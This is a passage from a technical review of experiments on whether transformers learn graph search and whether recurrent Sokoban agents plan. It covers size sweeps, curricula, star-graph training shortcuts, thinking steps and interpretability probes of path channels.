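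The other version, selection-inference, splits each step of the search in two. The network first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names one such neighbour. Networks with 4 layers did worse as the graphs grew to 45 vertices. On graphs of that size, increasing the number of parameters from 3.2 million to 40.3 million did not help.

On large graphs, the networks did well at selecting a vertex but poorly at naming an unvisited neighbour, even though naming a neighbour requires no lookahead. The network only has to find an edge that begins at a given vertex and check that its other end is not in the list of visited vertices. The trouble on large graphs may therefore have less to do with search than with learning to look things up in a long list of edges.

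Language models that write out their reasoning are far bigger than these networks, but they also have trouble with large problems. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar and colleagues (2025) built a set of 2,220 graph and proof problems with controlled lookahead. They concluded that the reasoning models of the time did not generalise beyond the complexity typical of their training examples.

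### Limits of the size sweeps

Saparov and colleagues conclude that simply making transformers larger will not lead to robust search, but their sweeps support a narrower claim. The largest network had 60.4 million parameters, which is tiny by language-model standards, and width is the only quantity they say they varied. Since parameters grow with the square of width, a 67-fold increase in parameters at constant depth makes a network only about eight times as wide.

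(These networks must have been much wider than 16. Eight layers of width 16 would have only about 12,000 parameters, while 0.9 million implies a width of about 140 and 60.4 million a width of about 1,100. The figure of 16 probably leaves out the entries that encode each token's identity and position.)

There is little theoretical reason to expect extra width to help here, since even the narrowest network was wide enough to store the sets of reachable vertices in a 31-vertex graph. Extra width could still have made training easier, but the sweep did not show this. Each size sweep kept depth fixed, so the results don't show whether deeper networks would train more easily.

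Another concern is that all the experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, with no retuning for each network size. Larger networks often need a different rate from smaller ones, and the comparison of ring-following networks showed that a rate that suits one design can make another fail. The fixed rate could therefore have hidden a benefit of size.

Four seeds per size are also few when luck matters so much. If a larger network had a 50% chance of success on each seed and a smaller one had 25%, the larger network would have no more successes than the smaller in about a third of such four-seed experiments.

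Saparov and colleagues concede that search might emerge in much larger models, and that curricula or looped transformers might make it easier to learn. Researchers have since studied all three possibilities. For instance, *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) examines whether a looped transformer can solve harder connectivity problems by running for more loops than it used in training.

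### Curricula and larger pretrained models

The most substantial follow-up is *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), by Huang, Nickell and colleagues, some of whom, including Saparov, also worked on the earlier research. They took pretrained language models and trained them further on proofs about invented properties. As before, the model had to name the next step in a single pass.

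The curriculum orders training from easy to hard. Each stage contains problems with every lookahead up to some maximum. When the model gets 98% of the latest 800 examples right, the maximum rises by a fixed amount and the next stage begins. The number of invented words grows with the maximum.

Theory gave some reason to expect this to work. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang et al., 2026) proves that a simplified transformer, trained on trees of depth 1 and then of depth 2, learns a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees.

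With the curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. Without it, accuracy stalled at about 45%. For lookaheads up to 128, training without the curriculum was enough, but it took 2.3 times as much compute as training with it. A pretrained model of this size can therefore learn to look much further ahead than any of the 2024 networks had to, even without a curriculum.

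The increments also had to be small. Raising the maximum by 64 at a time stalled at 128, and raising it by 32 stalled at 192, while increments of 8 and 16 both reached 256.

To test the effect of size, Huang and colleagues trained four Pythia models that had all been pretrained on the same text. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. The lookahead figures in the table show the last curriculum stage each model completed.

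| Model | Learning rate | Lookahead after 10²⁰ FLOPs | After 10²¹ FLOPs | At end of training | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.0001 | 7 | 9 | 9 | none fitted |
| Pythia-410M | 0.00005 | 30 | 44 | 46 | 51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.000027 | 34 | 58 | 75 | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.000027 | 31 | 94 | 133 | 235 |

Larger models got further, which contradicts the 2024 conclusion if that conclusion is meant to cover pretrained models. The advantage appeared only after a lot of training. After 10²⁰ FLOPs, the three larger models were almost level, so an experiment that stopped there would have found little benefit from going beyond 410 million parameters. The best learning rate for the smallest model was nearly four times the best rate for the two largest, so the 2024 results may well have been affected by not retuning the learning rate for each model size.

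The ceilings come from fitting a curve to each model's progress:

L = L_max (1 − exp(−(C / C₀)ᵏ))

where C is the training compute so far, L_max is the ceiling, and C₀ and k set the shape of the curve. For Pythia-1.4B, the ceiling is plausible. The model had reached 75 out of an estimated 82, and its last five stages used up about 42% of all its training compute. For Pythia-2.8B, the ceiling is much less certain. The model had covered only 57% of the estimated distance, the interval around the estimate runs from 175 to 315, and a power law with no ceiling was just as good at predicting how many updates the later stages would take. All the runs also used a single seed.

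The fitted ceiling depends on more than parameter count. Qwen3-0.6B has a ceiling of 324, about four times that of Pythia-1.4B, which is more than twice its size. These comparisons only partly separate the effects of depth and width. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, so the difference between their ceilings presumably comes from width, but Pythia-2.8B is both deeper and wider.

Pythia-160M is more than twice the size of the largest 2024 network, yet it reached a lookahead of only 9, while a far smaller 6-layer network had reached 20. The tasks differ in ways that may explain this. Pythia's input consists of sentences in which one invented word can take up several tokens, and its tokens can attend only to earlier ones.

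The proofs are easier than the 2024 graphs in another respect, because the hardest ones at each stage have only two chains, a right one and a wrong one, which start at the same point. When Huang and colleagues allowed more branches, the lookahead that Qwen3-0.6B reached with the same compute fell from 128 to 72 with three branches and 64 with four. They measured only the models' answers, so it is also unknown whether these models use path-merging.

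Pretraining greatly increased the lookahead that models reached. With 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs and learning rates tuned for each starting point, Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 63 from pretrained weights and 23 from random ones, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 244 from pretrained weights and 35 from random ones. With a third of that compute, a Pythia-1.4B checkpoint that had seen about 210 billion tokens in pretraining reached 57, while checkpoints that had seen 2 billion and 21 billion both reached 27.

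This complicates the comparison of sizes, because all four Pythia models in the table started from pretrained weights. The larger models may have done better because they had learned more during pretraining that helped with the task, not because larger networks learn to search more easily.

The 2024 experiments trained networks from random weights, and there is little new evidence about such networks. Given more than three times as much compute as in the comparison above, Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 61 from random weights, well beyond what a 49-vertex graph can require. A larger network with a curriculum and a tuned learning rate can therefore learn a long lookahead from scratch. But Huang and colleagues trained only two models this way, and with equal compute the smaller one reached a longer lookahead. Since the two also differ in design, this does not show whether size helps a network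 learn search from scratch.

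## Other graph tasks where larger transformers succeed or fail

Some transformers get better at graph problems as they grow, even when they start from random weights. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, found that wider networks did better on one task but not on a very similar one. Whether larger models do better seems to depend on the shortcuts a graph offers. In a second group of experiments, on star-shaped graphs, it depends on how the training examples present the answer.

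### One graph stored in the weights

The 2024 networks received a new graph with every problem. Roy and Saparov instead used one fixed graph per experiment and never listed its edges in the input, so the network had to store what it learned about the graph in its weights. Each training example consisted of two vertex names and a label, Y if a path led from the first to the second and N if not. The test used pairs absent from training: connected pairs at least two steps apart, the same pairs in reverse order, and pairs with no path in either direction.

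All the networks had 4 layers. The vector that encodes each vertex ranged from 32 to 1,024 numbers, and each setting was run with ten random seeds. One graph was a square grid of 100 vertices, with arrows running in one direction along each axis. The other had 100 vertices in ten separate chains.

On the grid, wider networks had lower test loss, and their accuracy approached 100%. On the chains, networks of every width learned the training pairs almost perfectly, but extra width raised test loss and did not improve accuracy.

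On the grid, two comparisons show whether one vertex can reach another, however far apart they are, without searching for a route. The vertices are numbered from 00 to 99 so that every arrow raises one digit by 1, and vertex 23, for example, leads to 33 and 24. Because a path can only raise digits, a vertex can reach another only if neither digit has to fall. Vertex 23 can reach 47, because 4 is at least 2 and 7 is at least 3, but it cannot reach 61, because 1 is less than 3.

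If Ψ(v) is the list of coordinates of vertex v, a path leads from u to v exactly when Ψ(v) − Ψ(u) has no negative entry. The vertex names are arbitrary, so the network has to learn the coordinates from the labelled pairs. A wider network may score better because it has learned more accurate coordinates, which would not help on a new graph, so the gain from width is not evidence of search. Roy and Saparov also call the method a heuristic, but they inferred its use from accuracy and loss and did not look for coordinates inside the networks.

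### Why the chains were harder

Separate chains do have simple coordinates of this kind, although Roy and Saparov suggest that chains are difficult because they lack them. If the chains and the positions along them are numbered from 0 to 9, position j in chain i can be given the coordinates (10i + j, j − 10i). Position 3 in chain 2 is then (23, −17). Position 7 in the same chain is (27, −13), which is higher in both coordinates, and position 7 in chain 4 is (47, −33), which is higher in the first and lower in the second. The comparison rule works for every pair, so the ten chains meet Roy and Saparov's own definition of a two-dimensional grid graph. The transformers evidently did not learn these coordinates in training.

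A shortage of connected examples may be part of the reason. The table gives the number of connected pairs in several of the graphs and the approximate test accuracy of networks that encode each vertex with 256 numbers.

| Graph | Vertices | Connected pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chains of 5 | 50 | 100 | 60% |
| 10 chains of 10 | 100 | 450 | 80% |
| 5 chains of 20 | 100 | 950 | near 100% |
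| 10 chains of 20 | 200 | 1,900 | near 100% |
| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 2,925 | near 100% |
| 1 chain of 100 | 100 | 4,950 | near 100% |

The low scores are worse than they look, because at most a third of the test pairs are connected and a network that always output N would score at least 67%.

The number of connected pairs cannot be the whole explanation. Roy and Saparov also varied the dimension of a 100-vertex grid from 1 to 5. The five-dimensional grid has about 1,400 connected pairs, more than the five chains of 20. But accuracy on it was much lower than on the one-dimensional grid, presumably because more coordinates are harder to learn.

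In the hard cases, increasing the width from 256 to 1,024 numbers per vertex did not help on graphs of 100 vertices split into 10, 15 or 20 chains, and it barely helped on the higher-dimensional grids. Increasing the graph to 400 vertices sharply improved accuracy on the chains and brought accuracy on the higher-dimensional grids closer to 100%. This is the reverse of the 2024 result, where larger graphs made training harder because each example was a harder problem. Here, a larger graph provides more labelled pairs from which to learn the same structure.

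Extra size can also stop helping once a network is big enough for its graph. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) studies language models that fill in missing links in an artificial knowledge graph, a set of facts about how entities relate. It finds that the smallest model size that reaches the best performance grows in proportion to a measure of the graph's complexity. Larger models can match that performance but may overfit if trained too long.

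### The star-graph failure

In other experiments, the training method kept accuracy flat as networks grew. The best-known example is *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), which uses star graphs with the edges listed in the prompt in random order. The network has to write out the whole arm that leads from the centre to the goal. Only the first step involves a choice, and the network could make it by tracing the arm backwards from the goal.

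Language models normally train by next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so they predict each token of the answer while seeing the correct tokens before it. On a star graph, this makes every step after the first easy. To predict the third vertex, for example, the network can take the second from the correct answer and look up the one edge that begins there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

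Once the network has learned this lookup, the later steps no longer train it to trace the arm backwards. The only remaining training signal is whether the first step is right, and accuracy on that step improves only when the whole backward trace works. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that if each of l steps could use any of c operations, training may have to search among cˡ combinations. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker if every step uses the same operation, or if a network can follow the arm in parallel, as in the doubling argument.

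The researchers checked that the networks had learned the lookup by supplying a random neighbour of the centre as the first step. On nearly all the graphs, the networks then followed that neighbour's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

They tested a 12-layer transformer of width 384, trained from random weights, and GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model with 36 layers and a width of 1,280. They also tried two other training methods. "Teacherless" training replaces the correct answer in the input with blank tokens, so the network must predict the whole arm from the graph alone. Reversed training has the network write the arm from the goal back to the centre. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each network got entirely right. Arm lengths include the centre.

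| Graph | Standard, 12 layers | Standard, 36 layers | Teacherless, 12 layers | Teacherless, 36 layers | Reversed, 12 layers | Reversed, 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 2 arms of 20 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

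With standard training, both networks did about as well as picking an arm at random. Mamba, a recurrent design with 12 layers, did no better. With teacherless training, only the larger transformer solved the graphs with five and ten arms. The same pair of networks therefore suggests that size is useless under one training method and very useful under another. (The larger network had also been pretrained, so its advantage may not come from size alone.)

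Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, which removes the shortcut. It still scored 50.2% with two arms and 18.9% with five. The first step is therefore hard to learn without help, and the shortcut seems to hurt by removing that help rather than by blocking a step that would otherwise be easy to learn.

### Changes that make the star graph learnable

The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained on star graphs in 2024 learned this first step, so not all transformers fail at it. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) compared several designs, with 11 seeds for nearly every setting. He proved that transformers can represent a solution, including those whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. But in his experiments, that design never learned the task when the edges were in random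 order.

Part of the problem was overfitting. There are so many ways to label the vertices that a network almost never sees the same graph with two different goals, so it can easily learn accidental patterns. Frydenlund added a second copy of each graph with a different goal. With this change, a 6-layer network whose tokens could attend in both directions solved the two-arm task from every seed, but the share of successful seeds fell to 45% with three arms, 18% with four and 9% with five. A larger network with more layers succeeded from every seed with two, three and five arms, and from 91% of seeds with four.

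This is rare evidence that extra layers can make a solution easier for training to find, since some seeds of the smaller network succeeded, which shows that it could already represent a solution. But only that design benefited. When Frydenlund enlarged a related network that processed the graph and the answer separately, the share of seeds that succeeded on two arms fell from 64% to zero. The language-model design failed at both sizes.

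In 2025, Frydenlund got the language-model design to learn the task too, using 8 layers, a width of 64 and a constant supply of new graphs. Several separate changes worked on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct vertices in the input during training
- training the network to rank all the vertices still to come, in order
- training on trees and testing on stars
- placing the goal at a random point along the arm
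- mixing arms of different lengths

The last two are especially informative because they leave the shortcut available. Frydenlund argues that they help by providing easier versions of the same problem. When the goal is two steps from the centre, the network needs only a short backward trace, which it can then extend to goals further away. This would also explain why Saparov and colleagues succeeded, since their training data mixed graphs of different sizes. However, none of Frydenlund's changes kept working as he increased the number or length of the arms.

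He also argues that the difficulty has little to do with planning. In one experiment, the networks had to write out which first vertex belonged with which goal before answering. They identified both sets of vertices but usually failed to match them, even though this only requires following each arm from one end to the other.

### Predicting one vertex further ahead

A smaller change to the training signal can be enough. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave transformers extra outputs, used only in training, that predict tokens further ahead. On star graphs with two arms of five vertices, accuracy with ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% as the researchers increased the data and the number of parameters. Predicting one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples.

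They explain the effect with a simplified two-layer network and arms of three vertices. While the network predicts the middle vertex, the extra output has to predict the next one, which is the goal. This output reads directly from the first layer, so it trains that layer to retrieve the goal. The second layer then only has to find the edge that ends at the goal. Without the extra output, the first training updates push the first layer's attention away from the goal.

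A standard 8-layer network showed a similar pattern on star graphs with five arms. When trained to predict the next token, it reached 97% on the training problems but only 20% on new ones, and it attended mainly to the start. When trained to predict three tokens at once, it reached 100% on both and attended mainly to the goal.

The order in which a network fills in its answer also matters. Masked diffusion models start with a blank answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that such models reach near-perfect accuracy on star graphs with five arms, and that only working backwards from the goal provides a reliable training signal.

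Tracing a path backward through a star graph is less obviously search than merging reachable sets on a branching graph, because there are no choices to make when moving backward through a star. Huang, Zhou and colleagues also tested 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the network must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. With seven variables and 45 conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the network was trained to predict seven tokens at once. The training objective therefore matters beyond star graphs, though accuracy alone does not show whether the network compares candidate solutions.

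### The same star, memorised

Storing the graph in the weights can make the first step learnable even with ordinary training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the edges of a single star graph, with up to 50,000 vertices, and on the first steps towards 75% of its endpoints. On some of these stars, the networks correctly predicted the first step towards every remaining endpoint, even though the training data never included the full paths to those endpoints.

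Following arms of up to ten edges should be hard to learn from the first step alone, for the reason Bachmann and Nagarajan gave, but the networks apparently avoided the problem. Their internal vector for each endpoint lay closer to the vector for the first vertex of its own arm than to the vectors for the first vertices of other arms. The network can then choose the first step by comparing the endpoint once with the centre's neighbours, without tracing the arm edge by edge.

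This resembles the grid shortcut, but the evidence is better because Noroozizadeh and colleagues examined the vectors themselves. The arrangement appeared even in networks trained only on single edges. It lets a network choose a correct first move many steps from the goal without searching at that point.

### Interpreting rising and flat accuracy

Rising accuracy with size can therefore reflect better coordinates, some other heuristic, or memorisation. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested binary trees, in which every vertex along the route branches, so looking up the next edge no longer reveals the later steps. Models given ordinary next-token training now did better with more parameters and more data. But the researchers caution that with half a million examples, a network of about 10.7 million parameters might memorise every possible problem on such a small tree. They consider comparisons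 with less data or smaller networks more meaningful.

Accuracy that does not improve with model size is just as ambiguous. On the star graph, the training signal was the cause, since adding one prediction target fixed the problem without a larger network. A size sweep that uses only one training method cannot rule out this cause, and the sweeps by Saparov and colleagues are open to the same doubt.

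Training paths that are too long for a network encourage the edge-count shortcut, but paths that are too short can also hide a benefit of depth. Ye and colleagues' simplified one-layer network can follow 3 steps, but when they trained it on paths of at most 2, it failed on longer ones.

If the same holds for deeper networks, adding layers without changing the data could mean that training never requires a network's full reach. Three layers can cover 27 steps, but no path in a 20-vertex graph is longer than 19 steps. A fair test of depth would require training deeper networks on longer paths, then testing the networks on graphs where counting edges gives the wrong answer.

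## Sokoban agents with more layers, more ticks and more training

The graph experiments trained networks on problems with known answers. A network that learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning receives only a score for how well it plays, so any procedure for looking ahead has to develop without examples of correct moves. Researchers have trained such networks with different numbers of layers and ticks, and followed some of them through two billion moves of training.

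### The puzzle and the levels

The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 board with walls around and inside it. The player moves up, down, left or right, and stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes.

These rules make some mistakes permanent. A box in a corner can never move again. A box against the outer wall can only slide along it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it away. Boxes can also block one another, so a push that looks like progress may make the level unsolvable.

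Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on up to 900,000 such levels. The training was model-free, meaning the networks had no built-in rules of the game or search algorithm. They earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and lost 1 for each box pushed off a target and 0.01 for every move.

Guez and colleagues graded the levels by whether earlier networks could solve them. Unfiltered levels come straight from the generator. Medium levels are those that a one-layer network with no memory between moves failed ten times. Hard levels are medium levels that a stronger network, with three layers and three ticks, also failed ten times. The grades measure difficulty for networks like these, and a search program might rank the levels differently. Most of the networks were trained on unfiltered levels, regardless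 of which levels they were later tested on.

### One move by DRC(3,3)

The main network in these experiments is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(D,N) has D layers and runs through all of them N times before each move, so DRC(3,3) has three layers and three ticks. Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a convolutional layer that keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square. On each tick, it updates them like this:

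new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

output = o × tanh(new memory)

The layer computes the new content and the three gates, f, i and o, from a patch of three squares by three. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to store and how much of the result to pass on. (The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.)

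A single move has five stages:

1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into 32 numbers for each square.
2. Layer 1 combines the encoded board with its own memory and with layer 3's output from the previous tick. Layer 2 combines the board with its own memory and layer 1's output, and layer 3 does the same with layer 2's output.
3. The network runs the three layers twice more, with the same weights and the same board.
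4. A small final network reads layer 3's output and the encoded board. It produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.
5. The player moves, and the layers keep their memories for the next move.

If s stands for all the memories, x for the encoded board and F for one pass through the three layers, the whole computation for move t is:

s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)

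Nine convolutions carry information nine squares, which is enough to cross the board but not to follow every route around the walls. Each layer therefore receives the average and the maximum of its previous output over the whole board. Without this extra input, the network learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well. The memory lets the network start a plan on one move and continue it on the next.

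### Layers against ticks

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with six other designs. The table shows the percentage of new unfiltered levels that each one solved.

| Network | After 20 million moves of training | After 1 billion moves |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | 21 | 84 |
| Flat LSTM | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | 12 | 56 |

The CNN is a plain convolutional network, and the ResNet is a deeper one in which blocks of layers add their results to their inputs. The flat LSTM has three layers, three ticks and a memory, but it stores the board as one list of numbers instead of square by square. I2A, ATreeC and VIN have some planning structure built in, but all three did worse than the CNN. I2A simulates future moves, ATreeC has the shape of a search tree, and VIN imitates a standard planning calculation.

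The ResNet applies 27 convolutions in a row before each move, three times as many as DRC(3,3), yet it failed on four times as many levels. A shortage of parameters probably doesn't explain this either. Some of the parameter counts published in 2019 were misprints, but when Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt the networks in 2024, the ResNet had 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3). Unlike the DRC, the ResNet has no memory, so it has to recompute its plan on every move.

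Three of the DRC networks apply nine layers per move but arrange them differently. In the table, the results for DRC(3,3) come from Taufeeque and colleagues, and those for the other two come from Bush and colleagues. The parameter counts are estimates based on about 149,000 parameters per layer, as in the rebuilt networks.

| Network | Layers × ticks | Parameters | New levels solved after 100 million moves |
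|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 1 × 9 | about 1.0 million | 84.9% |
| DRC(3,3) | 3 × 3 | about 1.3 million | 95.4% |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 × 1 | about 2.2 million | 94.2% |

The two groups used somewhat different training settings, so the small difference between DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) means little. The weak result for DRC(1,9) agrees with the 2019 sweep, in which repeating a single layer was also less effective. In that sweep, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but eventually reached about the same level.

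The extra layers eventually helped on harder problems. When Guez and colleagues trained both networks on medium levels, DRC(9,1) again learned more slowly at first, but after a billion moves it solved 94% of them, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Both networks apply nine layers per move, so the advantage must come from having nine different sets of weights instead of three sets used three times. Separate layers may learn more specialised steps, or a network with more parameters may simply do better.

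DRC(9,1), the best learned planner, also solved 80% of the hard levels, taking under 48 minutes for the whole set. A hand-written search algorithm that used the weaker DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94%, but took ten hours.

### Training on fewer levels

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, without looking inside their networks. They expected that a network that plans would do well on unfamiliar levels, learn from few examples and improve with extra computation time.

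To test how well the networks learn from few examples, DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) were trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. The generalization gap, which is the percentage of training levels solved minus the percentage of new levels solved, was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). The larger network overfitted much less, although extra parameters might seem to make memorising levels easier.

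DRC(3,3) also performed better than DRC(1,1) on levels with more boxes. Both networks had trained on levels with four boxes. With seven, the success rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1).

These results suggest that DRC(3,3) had learned a more general method, but they don't show that the method was search, since a good set of heuristics could also work on new levels. DRC(3,3) has more layers, more ticks and about 300,000 more parameters than DRC(1,1), and needs about three times as much computation. The comparison therefore can't show which of these made the difference.

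Better exploration during training does not fully explain DRC(3,3)'s advantage. Guez and colleagues also trained both networks to imitate an expert player, so neither had to discover good moves for itself. When the training set was small, the two networks made similar numbers of errors on the training levels, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels.

### Thinking steps and pacing

The researchers gave trained networks extra time to compute by making them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, but a flat LSTM did not improve.

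Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7 percentage points with six thinking steps, and a slight decline beyond 16 steps. The 4.7-point gain is a net figure, because with six steps DRC(3,3) solved 6.9% of all levels after previously failing them, but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved.

The gain comes largely from avoiding early mistakes. On the levels that DRC(3,3) solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. In one such attempt, it moved a box slightly out of place and then trapped a third box while pushing a second to its target. After six thinking steps, it moved the second box first and left room for the others.

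Extra computation helps some arrangements of layers much more than others. Five thinking steps add 45 layer applications to each of DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1). In experiments by Bush and colleagues, these steps raised the share of medium levels solved by 0.8% for DRC(1,9) and 5.3% for DRC(9,1). DRC(1,9) already runs its single layer nine times before each move, so more repetitions may help it little.

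DRC(3,3) also learned to use extra moves as time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the player sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every move reduces its reward. On the medium levels they recorded 13,702 such loops, most of which began within the first five moves. Adding six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early loops. The network's plan also improved faster during loops than at comparable moments in other levels.

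To check that the pacing was not aimless, they trained new versions of the network that could also stand still, at a smaller penalty than moving. These networks stood still more often, but the total number of steps spent looping or standing still hardly changed. Most of the pacing therefore seems to serve as thinking time.

Pacing makes the benefit of forced thinking steps harder to interpret, because a network that already pauses on difficult levels will gain less from a forced pause, even if it uses a lot of extra computation.

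### Two billion moves of training

Taufeeque and colleagues also tracked the benefit of thinking steps over training, measured as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million moves, about 3.5% of the full run, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it persisted on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

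The researchers suggest that the network got better at judging when to take its time on medium levels, so forced pauses added less. This is speculative, but it fits the pacing. It is also clear that the network was not getting worse at these levels, because its success rate without thinking steps kept rising:

| Moves of training | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
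|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

Each column comes from a single training run that the researchers selected for closer study. On medium levels, the ResNet needed about a billion moves to match what DRC(3,3) achieved in 100 million. Longer training narrowed the gap between them from 29 percentage points to 17. On unfiltered levels, the two networks finished with almost the same score, so testing only on those levels would have hidden most of DRC(3,3)'s advantage.

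DRC(3,3) kept improving long after the benefit of thinking steps had levelled off. The improvement could come from longer plans, better heuristics or both, and success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

DRC(1,1) solves fewer medium levels than the ResNet, but it also benefits from thinking steps and paces. Even a single layer applied once per move can therefore build a plan if it keeps its memory between moves. But its plans are reliable only over short distances, and extra thinking steps did not help it solve levels with longer solutions, although they helped DRC(3,3) do so. The comparison with DRC(1,1) is somewhat uncertain because the rebuilt version did not reproduce the 2019 learning curve.

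### Plans inside the networks

The behavioural tests cannot show how a network chooses its moves. Bush and colleagues therefore trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto it and from which side. Each prediction used only the 32 numbers the network stored for that square, and together the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

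To test whether the network relies on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's memory to represent the long route. Edits to layer 3 made the player take the long route 98.8% of the time, and made it push a box along the long route 80.6% of the time. Random edits of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

The planned routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once, and some changed after running into an obstacle. Based on a visual inspection of examples, Bush and colleagues compared this to parallel bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two meet. Over the first 50 million moves of training, the accuracy of the plans and the benefit of thinking steps rose together, which supports the idea that the network uses extra time to improve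 its plan.

Networks without recurrence also form plans. In a ResNet with 24 blocks, predictions of box movements improved until about the tenth block, and predictions of the player's movements until about the sixteenth. The network seems to plan the boxes' routes first and then the player's. A ResNet therefore builds its plan layer by layer within one move, whereas a DRC can also continue its plan over several moves.

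In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of the mechanism inside DRC(3,3). Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number per square, holding the same kind of information for the whole board. The researchers identified 59 "path channels" that hold the plan. For example, a high value for a square in one of the channels for pushing right means that a box on that square will move right.

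The weights that connect these channels extend a route about one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. In a form of backtracking, the same weights pass the negative value back along a route that runs into a wall, erasing its last few steps and letting another route grow in its place.

Two routes for the same box can also exist side by side for a while. Where they leave the box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for down and right, both routes stayed active. (Separate long-term channels hold plans for squares that another box has to cross first.)

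Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four networks trained from other seeds.

This mechanism helps explain why more thinking time does not always help. In 2024, the researchers adapted DRC(3,3) to larger boards by replacing its final stage. The adapted network solved winding corridors on boards of up to 15 × 15 squares, but failed at 16 × 16 no matter how many thinking steps it took. In 2025, they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level. Long routes therefore seem to fade before the network can complete them. If so, extra ticks alone would not be enough.

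### The disagreement over search

Researchers still disagree about whether all this amounts to search, which matters for whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded from two tests that it does not search. They looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one. They also found that the number of thinking steps a level required had little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The network might still have been using a search method that these tests could not detect.

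The mechanism described in 2025 provides much of what was missing. The network generates competing routes, weakens those that meet obstacles, and selects the stronger one. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the values in the path channels act as a rough score for each move.

But the score doesn't include the length of the route, even though every extra move reduces the reward. The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes because the shorter route's ends meet sooner, which gives it time to suppress the longer one. The researchers exploited this to make the network choose a longer route. The choice therefore depends more on which route connects first than on a comparison of predicted rewards.

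This is a weak reason to deny that the network searches. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, also finds the shortest path without scoring each path, because the shortest path is the first to reach the goal. So on a broad definition of search, DRC(3,3) searches for routes.

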